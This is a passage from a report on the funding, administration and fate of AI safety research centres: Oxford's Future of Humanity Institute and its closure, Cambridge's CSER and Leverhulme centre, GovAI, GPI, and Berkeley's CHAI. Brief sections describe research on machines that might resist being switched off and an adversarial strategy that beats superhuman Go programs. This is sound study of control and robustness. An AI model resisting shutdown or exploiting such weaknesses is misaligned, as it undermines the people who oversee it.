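The £4.2 million covers only the first four rows. Sandberg, the source of these figures, leaves the European money and the Future of Life Institute's grants out of the percentages, so the Martin School's share of total income was lower than the percentage given. The student newspaper Cherwell reports in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* that Musk gave £1 million in 2015. This is probably mostly the same money as the Future of Life Institute's grants, since that charity was passing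 on his donation. Apart from the European grants, almost all the institute's known income was private, much like MIRI's.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) explains why an institute with a budget of about £1 million a year wanted a large reserve. Most of its income came from academic grants, which arrived irregularly, and it often had to make job offers conditional on a particular grant coming through. Of the £1.6 million grant, £1 million went into unrestricted reserves, raising them from £327,000 to £1.327 million, and most of the rest was for new junior staff. The Future of Humanity Institute announced that it could now hire "more flexibly", though this was true only where money was the obstacle.

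Open Philanthropy also had reservations. Much of FHI's most valuable work came from Bostrom, whose own research was already funded, so doubling the budget might add much less than double the value. Bostrom gave junior researchers little guidance, and nobody else acted as a laboratory head who could help them choose and carry out projects. Open Philanthropy understood this to be a deliberate choice about how he spent his time, and not necessarily an unreasonable one.

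A year later, in 2018, Open Philanthropy offered the institute a grant that Sandberg puts at £13.3 million, over three times the £4.2 million. He says the donation behind it was then the largest in the faculty's history. Open Philanthropy's notice of the award, *Future of Humanity Institute*, gives a slightly higher maximum of £13,428,434 over three years. By January 2021 the funder had committed $12.25 million, or £9–10 million at the exchange rates of the time, and the rest depended on "successful hiring". Sandberg describes the institute's new money as unrestricted, but the largest parts of this award were for a training programme, research on biological risks and the governance of AI.

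At its maximum, the award came to about £4.5 million a year, more than four times what FHI had been spending in early 2017. To use it, the institute had to recruit dozens of people through a faculty used to replacing philosophers as they retired. Sandberg writes, without giving a figure, that much of the grant remained unspent because the faculty had too little administrative capacity for the hiring and later stopped the institute's hiring altogether.

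The expansion worked for a while. In 2018 FHI started scholarships for doctoral students across the university and a two-year programme for young researchers under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt. Just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff, besides interns and visitors, and was running out of room for desks. Jan Leike, who spent time at FHI, later helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. Owain Evans and two of the scholars produced a widely used test of whether models' answers are true. Staff also testified to parliaments and advised the United Nations.

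### The freeze

Several former employees told Ough that relations with the faculty worsened after Chris Timpson became chair in 2018. In 2019 FHI staff listed possible threats to the institute in a shared document and voted on them. Many suggested administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze. Another suggestion, that too much of the research would stay in private documents and have little effect, received ten votes. No suggestion received more than fifteen.

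The freeze on hiring and fundraising began in 2020. Sandberg says the faculty imposed it, while Ough attributes it to the university. FHI occasionally negotiated exceptions, and Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant for research scholars still went through Oxford. A further $400,000 for administration and operations went through an outside charity.

A hiring freeze is especially damaging to an institute that employs people on short contracts. FHI's contracts usually ran for two or three years, and it offered extensions to perhaps 30% of the people it hired. At that rate, if it had replaced nobody, a staff of 40 would have fallen to about 12 after three years without any dismissals. The actual decline was less regular, as the AI governance programme, by then FHI's largest team, became independent in 2021 and other researchers found jobs elsewhere. By June 2022, FHI's staff had shrunk to its 2017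 size.

Smaller delays added to the trouble. According to Sandberg, FHI staff once had to read and write 308 emails before they could use a small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved. An administrator jokingly made 308 emails a unit of work called "the Oxford". The figure comes from one bad case that FHI's staff had reason to remember, but there were others. Jan Kulveit, who had led a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19, wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of a second wave. A donor offered to pay, but the university would have found it too difficult to accept a grant that went partly to outside software engineers, so the extension never happened.

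FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was badly received. Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. His resignation letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with Oxford. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, which Bostrom thought set back FHI's dealings with administrators by about a year. In 2022 staff lost the ability to update the institute's website. Tanya Singh, who ran much of the institute's administration and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left that June. The faculty lent FHI a part-time replacement who covered a fraction of her hours.

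Two scandals followed. Late in 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency company collapsed in a fraud. He had been a leading donor to the effective altruism movement, which had close ties to FHI. On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to a discussion list in 1996, because he had learned that Émile Torres, a critic who had found it, was about to release it. In the email, written when he was 23, Bostrom said that Black people were less intelligent than white people, added that he thought this was true, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear the remark. In the apology he called the email "disgusting" and repudiated it. He attributed some differences in skills to unequal access to education, food and health care, and said that possible genetic causes were outside his expertise. Torres saw both documents as evidence of a link between FHI's philosophy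 and eugenics. Some of Bostrom's colleagues also disliked the apology.

The university suspended Bostrom and forbade him to contact his staff. The staff wanted to know what would happen to FHI, but Ough heard that the university would discuss this only with Bostrom, as director. In August 2023 the university wrote to Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere, and he returned to work. Senior staff had meanwhile considered several ways to save the institute: giving its management to a chief executive, moving to an Oxford college or the physics faculty, and leaving the university. None succeeded, partly because people valued the connection with Oxford.

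In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT technician told him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

### Who was to blame

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Bostrom also spoke of a "pressure to conform", as Cherwell reports, and Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation". All the former staff whom Ough asked about the freeze and related measures believed these were meant to throttle FHI's work. These people saw the delays and restrictions themselves, so their accounts are good evidence that these happened. Their claims about the faculty's motives, including the suspicion that philosophers sabotaged the move to physics, have much weaker support because nobody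 from the faculty has confirmed them.

Other insiders put more of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was an administrator at the institute some years before the freeze and went on to run a similar centre at Cambridge, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The university reprimanded staff for using Gmail instead of its own email system and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty had to pay the bill. Cremer called Bostrom's leadership autocratic and said that it had drowned out signs of trouble. Cotton-Barratt's letter matters more than most of these recollections because he wrote it while the institute could still be saved, and hoped that it would help. It also agrees with Open Philanthropy's observation in 2017, before relations broke down, that Bostrom gave little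 time to his junior staff.

Oxford has said very little about the closure. It told Ough that it regularly considers "the best structures" for research and had decided to close FHI after doing so, and it thanked the institute for its contribution. Timpson declined to comment. According to Bostrom, the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI and that the 1996 email had played no part in the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him. The faculty has not said publicly how much of its administrators' time FHI took up or what changes it had requested, so its best arguments may be missing from the record.

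The email cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years earlier, though it may have made a rescue harder. Simple hostility to the subject is not a very good explanation either. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which also studied large questions about the future and employed a co-founder of effective altruism, was still part of the same faculty when Ough wrote about FHI in November 2024. He describes GPI as "more academically legible". Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford also announced a new laboratory in the faculty for philosophical work on AI.

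A more likely explanation is that the faculty and FHI judged work by different standards, and that the 2018 grant turned this from an irritation into a serious problem. Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef in which FHI was a fish that "grew too big for its hole". A faculty can easily tolerate a few eccentric colleagues with different standards, but forty of them, with a large grant and an urgent need for contracts, create a lot of work for administrators whose own colleagues may see little benefit from it.

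### Advice to successors

Sandberg's final report criticises FHI for investing too little in university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty. He writes that the institute also misjudged several times how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and kept the informal habits of a small group for too long. He recommends that organisations find friendly people on the other side who can translate, and change their internal structure as they grow.

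He is prouder of the decision to take up subjects before they were fashionable and stay with them for years. This required stability, and he concludes that long-term funding with few conditions is worth more than a large sum. FHI's own finances support this conclusion. The institute did much of its most influential work, including *Superintelligence*, on a few hundred thousand pounds a year, and could not spend a large part of its biggest grant. He also advises successors to hire from many disciplines, not to insist on conventional qualifications, and to find administrators who are curious about the research. Many of FHI's best administrators joined in the discussions and helped write papers.

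Sandberg's advice on contracts is harder to accept. He recommends short renewable ones because dismissing anyone at Oxford was practically impossible, and an institute that gives unusual people a chance will sometimes choose badly. He also thinks short contracts attracted people who loved the work and put off careerists. But they must also have put off some good researchers with families or secure jobs elsewhere, and he admits in his personal essay that they "really bit us once we could not hire". An independent institute can dismiss people, so it has less need of such contracts.

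An unnamed FHI member quoted by Sandberg doubts that anyone could reproduce the institute by copying its structure. Sandberg himself concludes that a successor should first ask which topics matter most. Few of FHI's senior members have tried again inside a university. Bostrom told Ough that he had had his "fill of academia". Sandberg now works partly at an academic institute in Stockholm that isn't part of a university, and Armstrong co-founded a company. By 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, one of FHI's earliest researchers, had joined Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford with no formal tie to the university.

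## Centres at Cambridge, and the Oxford governance programme that became independent

FHI's closure might reflect how universities treat this kind of research, or only how one faculty got on with one director. Four organisations that shared people, donors or offices with FHI allow a rough comparison. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence are both at Cambridge and still open. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began as part of FHI and left Oxford in 2021. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) stayed in FHI's faculty and closed in 2025.

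### Two centres at Cambridge

Huw Price, who held a chair in philosophy at Cambridge, founded CSER in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype developer who also donated to MIRI. *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* reports that the founders announced it before they had premises or long-term funding. Price then asked FHI to join him in applying for grants, and they sent their first application to the European Research Council the following January.

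*CSER funding update* reports that a bid to the council called "A New Science of Existential Risk" reached the final round but failed. Private sponsors meanwhile paid for workshops, publicity and work on more grant applications. The first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, almost three years after the announcement. FHI had opened with three years of funding already promised by James Martin. CSER had better-known founders than FHI but took much longer to employ anyone.

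The centre later grew to a full-time team of fourteen. Its *About us* page lists four subjects: biological risks, environmental risks, risks from AI, and the management of extreme technological risk. The control problem is only one part of the work on AI risk. CSER's *Fundraising Success* lists donors including the Templeton World Charity Foundation, the Blavatnik Family Foundation, an environmental foundation, and the Future of Life Institute, a charity that also funded FHI's researchers. No single donor seems to have been as important to CSER as Open Philanthropy was to FHI.

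Even the director's post depended on a gift. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*, the notice of a further $1 million grant, says that the institute's earlier support had paid for a director for five years, and that CSER could not have recruited one without it. Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, became director in July 2023.

The Leverhulme centre had a much easier start. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former FHI administrator who was by then running CSER, announced its funding and leaders together in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge University* (2015). Price and the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani would lead the centre from Cambridge, with branches at Oxford under Nick Bostrom, at Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan and at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. The centre opened in October 2016. Price's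 *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* gives the core grant as £10 million over ten years.

That is £1 million a year among four universities, about as much as FHI alone was spending in early 2017. The grant's length was far more unusual than its amount, since ten years is long enough to see a doctoral student through to a lectureship. Like most of FHI's funding, the money was private, but it came from a funder with no particular interest in the control problem. The Leverhulme Trust, which the soap manufacturer William Lever endowed in his will, supports academic research in almost every subject. Its willingness to back a centre with Bostrom as a partner suggests that FHI still had a good name among academic funders in 2015.

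The centre worked on many subjects. The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, a fundraising page, mentions algorithmic transparency, automated warfare, consciousness, feminist AI and the effects of AI on democracy. This range fits a guess by one of the centre's researchers that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to AI safety, and the share that deals with control must be smaller. The programme closest to control is probably AI: Futures and Responsibility, which Ó hÉigeartaigh leads jointly for the two centres.

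### From grants to teaching posts

In November 2023 Cambridge put both centres into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which develops AI systems. The institute is part of the School of Arts and Humanities. At the launch, the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* listed lessons from Covid-19, the misuse of generative AI and "emotion-enhanced AI" as major strands of research. None of these is mainly about keeping control of very capable machines.

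The institute also offers master's degrees in AI ethics, global risk and human-inspired AI, and a doctorate in human-inspired AI, according to Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*. The institute has announced six new assistant professors, two in each centre, all of whom would teach. One of them, the psychologist Lucius Caviola, had worked at GPI in Oxford. In 2026 the institute's *Academic staff* page listed 27 people across the three centres.

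A teaching post is safer than a research contract because students still need teaching when a grant runs out. Courses also bring in fees, which give a university a financial reason to keep the people who run them. FHI had almost no such posts or courses, and ran no degree that the faculty would have had to replace.

Cambridge has also provided the kind of administration that FHI lost. In June 2026 it advertised for a permanent manager who would oversee the institute's recruitment, grants and budget and report to a senior official of the School. The University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026) puts spending at about £6 million a year for all three centres. An experienced manager who answered to both sides might have prevented some of the quarrels at Oxford, but probably not the disagreement about what good research was.

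The Leverhulme grant's ten years, counted from the centre's opening, ended in October 2026. Cambridge does not appear to have announced another core grant of similar size, and the centre is seeking support from philanthropic donors and companies. The grant was worth £1 million a year, some of it for the other universities, so it covered at most about a sixth of what the new institute now spends. Losing it would be serious for the centre but would not necessarily endanger the institute.

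Both centres have new leaders. The Leverhulme centre's executive director is Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's page *Dr Rachel Adams* describes the Global Centre's work as research on inclusive and equitable uses of AI. CSER's director is S.M. Amadae, a political scientist who works mainly on nuclear war and collective action. Her Institute for Technology and Humanity profile dates her arrival to March 2025, less than two years into Connelly's five-year post, though University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* still called her the "new Director" in May 2026. Both centres look fairly secure as parts of Cambridge, but most of the money from a donor who cared only about the control problem would go to other work.

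### The governance programme leaves Oxford

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, started the Governance of AI Program at FHI in 2017. It studied the political side of the control problem: who should be allowed to build very capable systems, what checks they should have to pass, and how rival companies or countries might agree to be careful. Answering these questions requires lawyers, economists and specialists in international relations, whom a philosophy faculty would not normally employ.

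The programme left in 2021, during FHI's freeze, and became GovAI. Dafoe went to DeepMind, and Ben Garfinkel, another FHI researcher, took over. GovAI was at first a project of Effective Ventures, a charity that existed to make such projects easy to run. The charity handled payroll, contracts and donations for several organisations in the effective altruism movement.

The freeze probably hurried the move, but it may not have been the only reason. Sandberg describes a habit at FHI of taking up a neglected subject, showing that progress was possible, and "setting it free" once it was established. AI governance was a good candidate for this by 2021 because donors and governments were taking an interest, and the programme might have outgrown even a supportive faculty.

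Outside Oxford, GovAI could appoint people without a faculty panel, accept grants without checking that university administrators had time to handle them, and set its own salaries. The university's pay was modest. The Global Priorities Institute's *Senior Research Fellow in Economics*, an advertisement for experienced postdoctoral researchers, offered between £41,526 and £49,553 for a four-year post. AI companies recruit from the same pool and pay several times as much. A charity can rarely match them, but it can narrow the gap for someone it badly wants to keep.

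GovAI used this freedom partly for training, through fellowships of about three months in which people from law, policy or science try out research on AI governance. Dozens of such brief appointments would have been difficult at a university under a hiring freeze. GovAI now has dozens of staff and fellows, and it still relies on philanthropic grants, including some from Open Philanthropy. Its researchers write mainly for policymakers, on subjects such as the regulation of frontier models and the use of computing power as a means of control. They can publish a report as soon as it is ready, which matters when a government is drafting rules.

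By leaving Oxford, GovAI gave up the university's name, which had helped an unfamiliar subject get a hearing, and the prospect of its own doctoral students and professorships. It also lost the outside academics on appointment panels, who had been a nuisance to FHI but were some check on a group hiring only people who already agreed with it. Informal ties to the university lasted. The Global Priorities Institute's publications include a 2024 paper that its founding director, Hilary Greaves, wrote with GovAI's Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung and two others. *Societal adaptation to advanced AI* argues that as AI gets cheaper, it becomes harder to stop people from obtaining a dangerous capability, so societies also need ways to avoid, withstand and repair the harm.

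### The institute that did fit in

GPI, founded in 2018, is the most useful comparison with FHI because it was in the same faculty, had the same main donor and also studied the long-term future. Its researchers asked how someone who wants to do as much good as possible should choose between causes, and most of them wrote for philosophy and economics journals. It ran 20 academic workshops. Assistants from its economics programme went on to universities such as MIT, Stanford and the London School of Economics.

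GPI published on the control problem, though AI was only one of its many subjects. Elliott Thornley wrote several papers on how to design machines that would not resist being switched off. David Thorstad disagreed with many of FHI's researchers in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* and *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*. His papers are evidence that GPI could employ a critic of the field's main assumptions, and both Carla Cremer and Sandberg thought FHI needed more such critics.

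GPI also dealt better with the boundaries between disciplines, which had limited FHI's senior appointments. It advertised its economics fellowships in partnership with Oxford's Department of Economics, although the posts were formally in philosophy. Economists could therefore work alongside other economists on research their field would recognise as economics, and the philosophers did not have to judge that research alone.

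GPI was treated very differently from FHI. After June 2021 Open Philanthropy gave GPI almost £6.5 million in four grants: £2,005,206, £2,065,000 and two totalling £2,395,000. GPI received at least the first two while FHI was under its freeze. GPI also kept recruiting, and brought in a second director, the economist Eva Vivalt, who explains in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she took leave from the University of Toronto for the job. Oxford's general hiring pause at the start of the pandemic might account for the start of FHI's freeze, but it cannot explain why GPI could hire for years afterwards and FHI could not.

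This makes it unlikely that the faculty objected to private money, to Open Philanthropy or to research on the far future. But the grants are weaker evidence of goodwill than they seem. The £2,065,000 went through Effective Ventures, and the last two grants went through both Effective Ventures and the university, all for operational costs. GPI may have faced some of the same trouble with university administration and got around it by paying for things outside the university.

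GPI closed at the end of July 2025. It announced that other researchers would carry on many of its lines of work, but gave no reason for closing. The faculty may have wanted the space or the administrators' time back, the donors may have lost interest, or the senior staff may have had other plans. If the faculty closed it, the case against Oxford becomes much stronger, because GPI had the conventional publications that FHI lacked. Little can be inferred about the faculty if the donors or senior staff withdrew first.

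Oxford's philosophers still work on AI. In 2024, Philipp Koralus, a member of the faculty, became the first McCord Professor of Philosophy and AI and director of a Human-Centered AI Lab. Daily Nous' *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024) reports that the Cosmos Institute, which the AI entrepreneur Brendan McCord founded, pays for the lab. A single donor is again funding work on AI, this time under a director with a named chair.

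### What four cases can prove

| Organisation | Host unit | Main money | Relations with host | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSER | Cambridge; School of Arts and Humanities since 2023 | Many private donors, mostly for particular projects or posts | No known public dispute | Open |
| Leverhulme centre | Cambridge; School of Arts and Humanities since 2023 | One ten-year core grant | No known public dispute | Open, with the ten years over |
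| GovAI | FHI, in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, until 2021 | Philanthropic grants | Under FHI's freeze from 2020 | Left in 2021; open |
| GPI | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, with links to economics | General and operational grants, mainly from one donor | Could still hire during FHI's freeze | Closed in 2025 |

The Cambridge centres show that a university can house such work for a decade or more on private money. Bostrom is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the failures at Oxford, since GPI lasted only seven years even though neither of its directors had his reputation for neglecting the faculty. Institutes of fixed-term researchers are plausibly fragile in any university, and bad relations with the faculty only make them fail sooner. Cambridge's move towards teaching posts fits this explanation, as does the new Oxford chair.

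But these four cases are more accurately counted as two, one for each university. Price helped to found both Cambridge centres, which now share an institute and a budget. GovAI was part of FHI, and GPI shared FHI's faculty and largest donor. With only two cases, almost any difference between Oxford and Cambridge could be the cause. The Cambridge centres were also easier to accommodate. Cambridge has never had to decide what to do with forty people working mainly on FHI's questions. Its centres studied many subjects that a humanities school already recognised, and neither received a grant as large and sudden as FHI's in 2018.

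## The Center for Human-Compatible AI: a professor's centre in a computer science department

Stuart Russell already had a permanent post and a laboratory full of students when he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016) dates the launch to 29 August 2016. Russell had taught AI in the computer science department for decades, so Berkeley did not have to find a department for an unfamiliar subject, as Oxford had to for FHI. He had also co-written the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which almost 1,500 universities use, according to his *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (2020).

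Seven other professors joined him: Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. All were computer scientists except Griffiths, a psychologist. Their university jobs did not depend on the centre, which needed money mainly for students, postdoctoral researchers and a few administrators.

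### The founding grant

Most of this money came from Open Philanthropy, which gave $5,555,550 over five years. Its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* presents the grant mainly as a way to help create a research field. A centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps move into it, and would let those already interested spend more time on it. Open Philanthropy also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure the subject's place within machine learning. It had been studying how philanthropists had built other fields, and had found that successful efforts very often included new academic centres.

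The other reason was Russell himself. Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI, and it thought he communicated well and had a good reputation.

Russell already had about $2.1 million from other sources. The Future of Life Institute had given $340,000, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had given $280,000. The remaining $1.5 million came from the Leverhulme Trust over ten years, presumably as Berkeley's share of the grant for the Cambridge-led centre. Most of the $2.1 million was already committed or soon would be, and Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce a centre without much more funding.

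Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of American computer science, for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result because competition for these grants was strong. He probably did not get the money. CHAI later described its main support as gifts, and it did not hold its first government-funded workshop until October 2022.

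### A forecast that failed on spending

Open Philanthropy recorded a forecast with the grant. It gave a 50% chance that two things would both be true in two years: the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation.

CHAI's spending fell short, at $1.45 million in 2018 and $2 million in 2019 according to figures compiled for donors, so it reached the threshold about a year late. Russell had thought the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. A likely reason for the delay is that a centre built on doctoral students grows slowly, because departments admit them once a year and each professor can supervise only a limited number. Lack of money does not explain it, since CHAI had planned to spend around $3 million in 2019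 and finished that year with about $4.65 million in cash and pledges.

The centre did better on reputation. In December 2017 Daniel Dewey, the programme officer who had studied MIRI's research, wrote in Open Philanthropy's suggestions for donors that CHAI seemed to be helping the field grow. A leading machine-learning conference, now called NeurIPS, had chosen the centre's paper *Inverse Reward Design* for a talk, and Dewey knew of no AI safety paper that mainstream researchers had received better. CHAI's researchers also told him that many applicants to Berkeley's doctoral programme in AI were mentioning safety. Dewey was not one of the technical advisers, but his evidence suggests that at least one of them would probably have agreed. The forecast as a whole still failed, but this is weak evidence about Open Philanthropy's judgement, since half of all forecasts made at 50% should fail.

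### Machines that do not know what people want

At the launch, Russell said that keeping AI under human control would take "cast-iron formal proofs, not just good intentions", according to TerraSwarm (2016), another research project with Berkeley members. The proofs were to cover a new kind of machine, for which Russell proposed three principles to replace the standard model's fixed objective: the machine's purpose is to help people get the future they prefer, it is uncertain what they prefer, and it treats their behaviour as evidence of their preferences.

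The centre's main mathematical version of this is the assistance game. A person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The machine has to learn them from the person's instructions, choices and corrections, and the person may act partly to teach it. Because the machine is uncertain about the preferences, it has a reason to ask questions, avoid steps it cannot undo and, under some conditions, let people switch it off.

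*Inverse Reward Design* applies the idea to a written objective. Suppose an engineer trains a delivery robot on maps that contain only roads and grass, and gives it a penalty for driving on grass. If the robot later meets a pond and takes the objective literally, it may drive in, because the pond carries no penalty. With inverse reward design, the robot infers that the engineer chose the penalty with only roads and grass in mind. The objective is then good evidence about those surfaces but very weak evidence about ponds, so a cautious robot goes round.

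The proofs depend on how accurately the machine's model describes people. Someone who keeps losing at chess probably wants to win and plays badly, but the same moves would fit a strong player who wants to lose. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that any behaviour is compatible with any preferences if the machine may assume any kind of irrationality. The following year Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at CHAI, and three colleagues tested whether a program could learn people's biases and goals together. In small simulated worlds it did reasonably well, provided it assumed that people were close to rational, which may be least true when they make their most important decisions.

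Russell also acknowledges a problem with the first version of the theory: it treats preferences as stable. A machine built on it might change what people want to make them easier to satisfy, much as he thinks social media algorithms already do. Another problem is deciding what a machine should do when it serves many people who disagree. Russell taught a graduate course on this problem in 2020 with two philosophers and an economist.

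### Doctoral students as the workforce

In 2020 CHAI had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated professors and other affiliates, a staff of five and about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, roughly 25 of them doctoral students. Russell's *CHAI 2022 Progress Report* (2022) repeats these figures but also mentions eight new graduate students, so the later total is uncertain.

Most of CHAI's researchers arrive through Berkeley's yearly admissions, whereas FHI needed the faculty's agreement for each new post. Several of the centre's professors sit on the AI laboratory's admissions committee. Other researchers come through courses. Jaime Fernández Fisac, now a professor at Princeton, became interested after attending one that Russell and Dragan taught in spring 2016, before the centre opened.

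Students also cost less than experienced staff, and some bring their own fellowships. CHAI planned to spend about $2.15 million in 2020, while MIRI spent about $7.7 million. Nobody expects students to stay, so the centre does not have the problem FHI has when it cannot renew good researchers' contracts and they leave. But CHAI regularly loses people just as they become most productive. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who did much of the early work on assistance games, finished his doctorate and took a post at MIT.

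Doctoral students need publications to get their next jobs, which suited Russell's plan for changing the field. He wanted the new model to become normal among AI researchers rather than stay within "a relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". The centre therefore sent most of its papers to the most selective general conferences on AI, machine learning and robotics. Russell also put the argument into the 2020 fourth edition of his textbook, which describes the dangers of fixed objectives and includes most of the centre's technical results, so students learn them as part of ordinary AI.

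One result suggests that MIRI's work was sometimes closer to what academic venues would publish than the institute's Nate Soares thought. He had complained that such conferences would not take that kind of work. The result concerns two programs that can read each other's code and must decide whether to cooperate. Each will cooperate if it can prove that the other will, which seems to lead to an endless regress. Researchers at MIRI conjectured that programs with limited computing time could escape the regress, but found the result hard to write up rigorously enough for reviewers. Andrew Critch worked out a proof at MIRI and took it through peer review after moving to CHAI, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019.

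CHAI's researchers published 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021, but that total overstates how much work they did on control. Of their eight papers at NeurIPS's main conference in 2020, about half concerned human preferences or harmful side effects, and the others were on more general problems, such as planning and imitation. The publication list also includes *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, a test of general knowledge that AI companies later used to show how capable their models were. General conferences reward contributions to machine learning, whether or not those contributions make machines easier to control.

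Some of the centre's research was on finding weaknesses in AI systems. Russell's *CHAI Progress Report May 2022 – May 2023* (2023) describes how a team including the doctoral students Adam Gleave and Michael Dennis beat Go programs that play far better than any person, using a strategy that no human player would fall for. A system can therefore outperform every expert in ordinary play and still fail badly against an opponent who looks for its mistakes.

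### Where the graduates went

The three progress reports name twelve people who trained at the centre or with its professors, and where they went next.

| Destination | Former students and postdoctoral researchers |
|---|---|
| University, as professors | Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Karthika Mohan (Oregon State), Andrea Bajcsy (Carnegie Mellon) |
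| University, as postdoctoral researchers | Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Cornell Tech), Vael Gates (Stanford), Paria Rashidinejad (Berkeley) |
| Company | Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis (DeepMind), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise) |
| New nonprofit | Adam Gleave (FAR.AI) |

Eight of the twelve stayed in universities, a high proportion for a field where companies were hiring eagerly. But the list of graduates is incomplete. Russell chose the first few names because he expected them to be influential, and Mohan had come as a postdoctoral researcher. Sadigh belonged to another Berkeley laboratory and finished her doctorate in 2017, so CHAI deserves only limited credit for her career. Not all the jobs concern the control problem; Cruise, for example, was developing self-driving cars.

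Hadfield-Menell's appointment is better evidence that the subject had become respectable. Russell believed that Hadfield-Menell was the first person hired as a professor by a major university after a job talk about the new model and the risks of misaligned AI. A professor can train his own students for decades without CHAI's money. Shah instead joined DeepMind's technical safety team, which may matter as much because he could work on the most advanced systems there.

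### The second grant and a way round the university

Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a grant of $11,955,246 over five years to expand research and student training. That is about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the annual value of the first grant.

Some money also went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an outside nonprofit that helps university research groups. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* records a grant of $403,890 in July 2017, less than a year after the centre opened. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*, a copy of the funder's record, shows another $705,000 in 2019, partly for machine-learning researchers hired by BERI. Good Ventures, which funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists $1,126,160 for a computing cluster and a part-time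 administrator to help run it. A grant for interns, originally $500,000, had grown to $1,050,000 by May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*.

These four grants total about $3.3 million, some of it for BERI's own costs, compared with the $17.5 million that Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley directly. The grants went through BERI because it provides services that Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — University Collaboration Program* describes as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". Russell's position evidently did not spare CHAI the administrative trouble that FHI had. But CHAI had an outside body's help from its first year, and nobody at Berkeley seems to have objected in public.

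Several charity evaluators recommended CHAI, but their recommendations are not really independent of Open Philanthropy's. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI* praises the centre's research and the academic legitimacy it gives the subject, but defers to Dewey on the centre's effect on the field. It also discloses that Open Philanthropy had given Founders Pledge unrelated grants. Townsend (2021), in *Research notes for "Beneficial artificial intelligence"*, relied mainly on Founders Pledge and Open Philanthropy when he wrote a guide for the charity Giving What We Can. He was unsure whether more donations to CHAI would reduce the risk at all, partly because a lack of money might not be limiting its work. The centre's slow early spending somewhat supports this doubt.

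### The centre in 2026

CHAI invited about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop, at Asilomar on the California coast in June 2026. The first workshop, in 2017, had 30 participants, and the 2023 workshop had more than 200. The meetings seem to influence what people work on. Just over half the participants in 2020 said they had made significant changes to their research as a result, though this was their own assessment and the organisers had chosen them for their interest in the subject.

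The programme has become much broader than Russell's original idea. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) listed fifteen subjects for posters, including the safety of large language models, interpretability, governance and formal verification. Assistance games shared one entry with human–AI collaboration.

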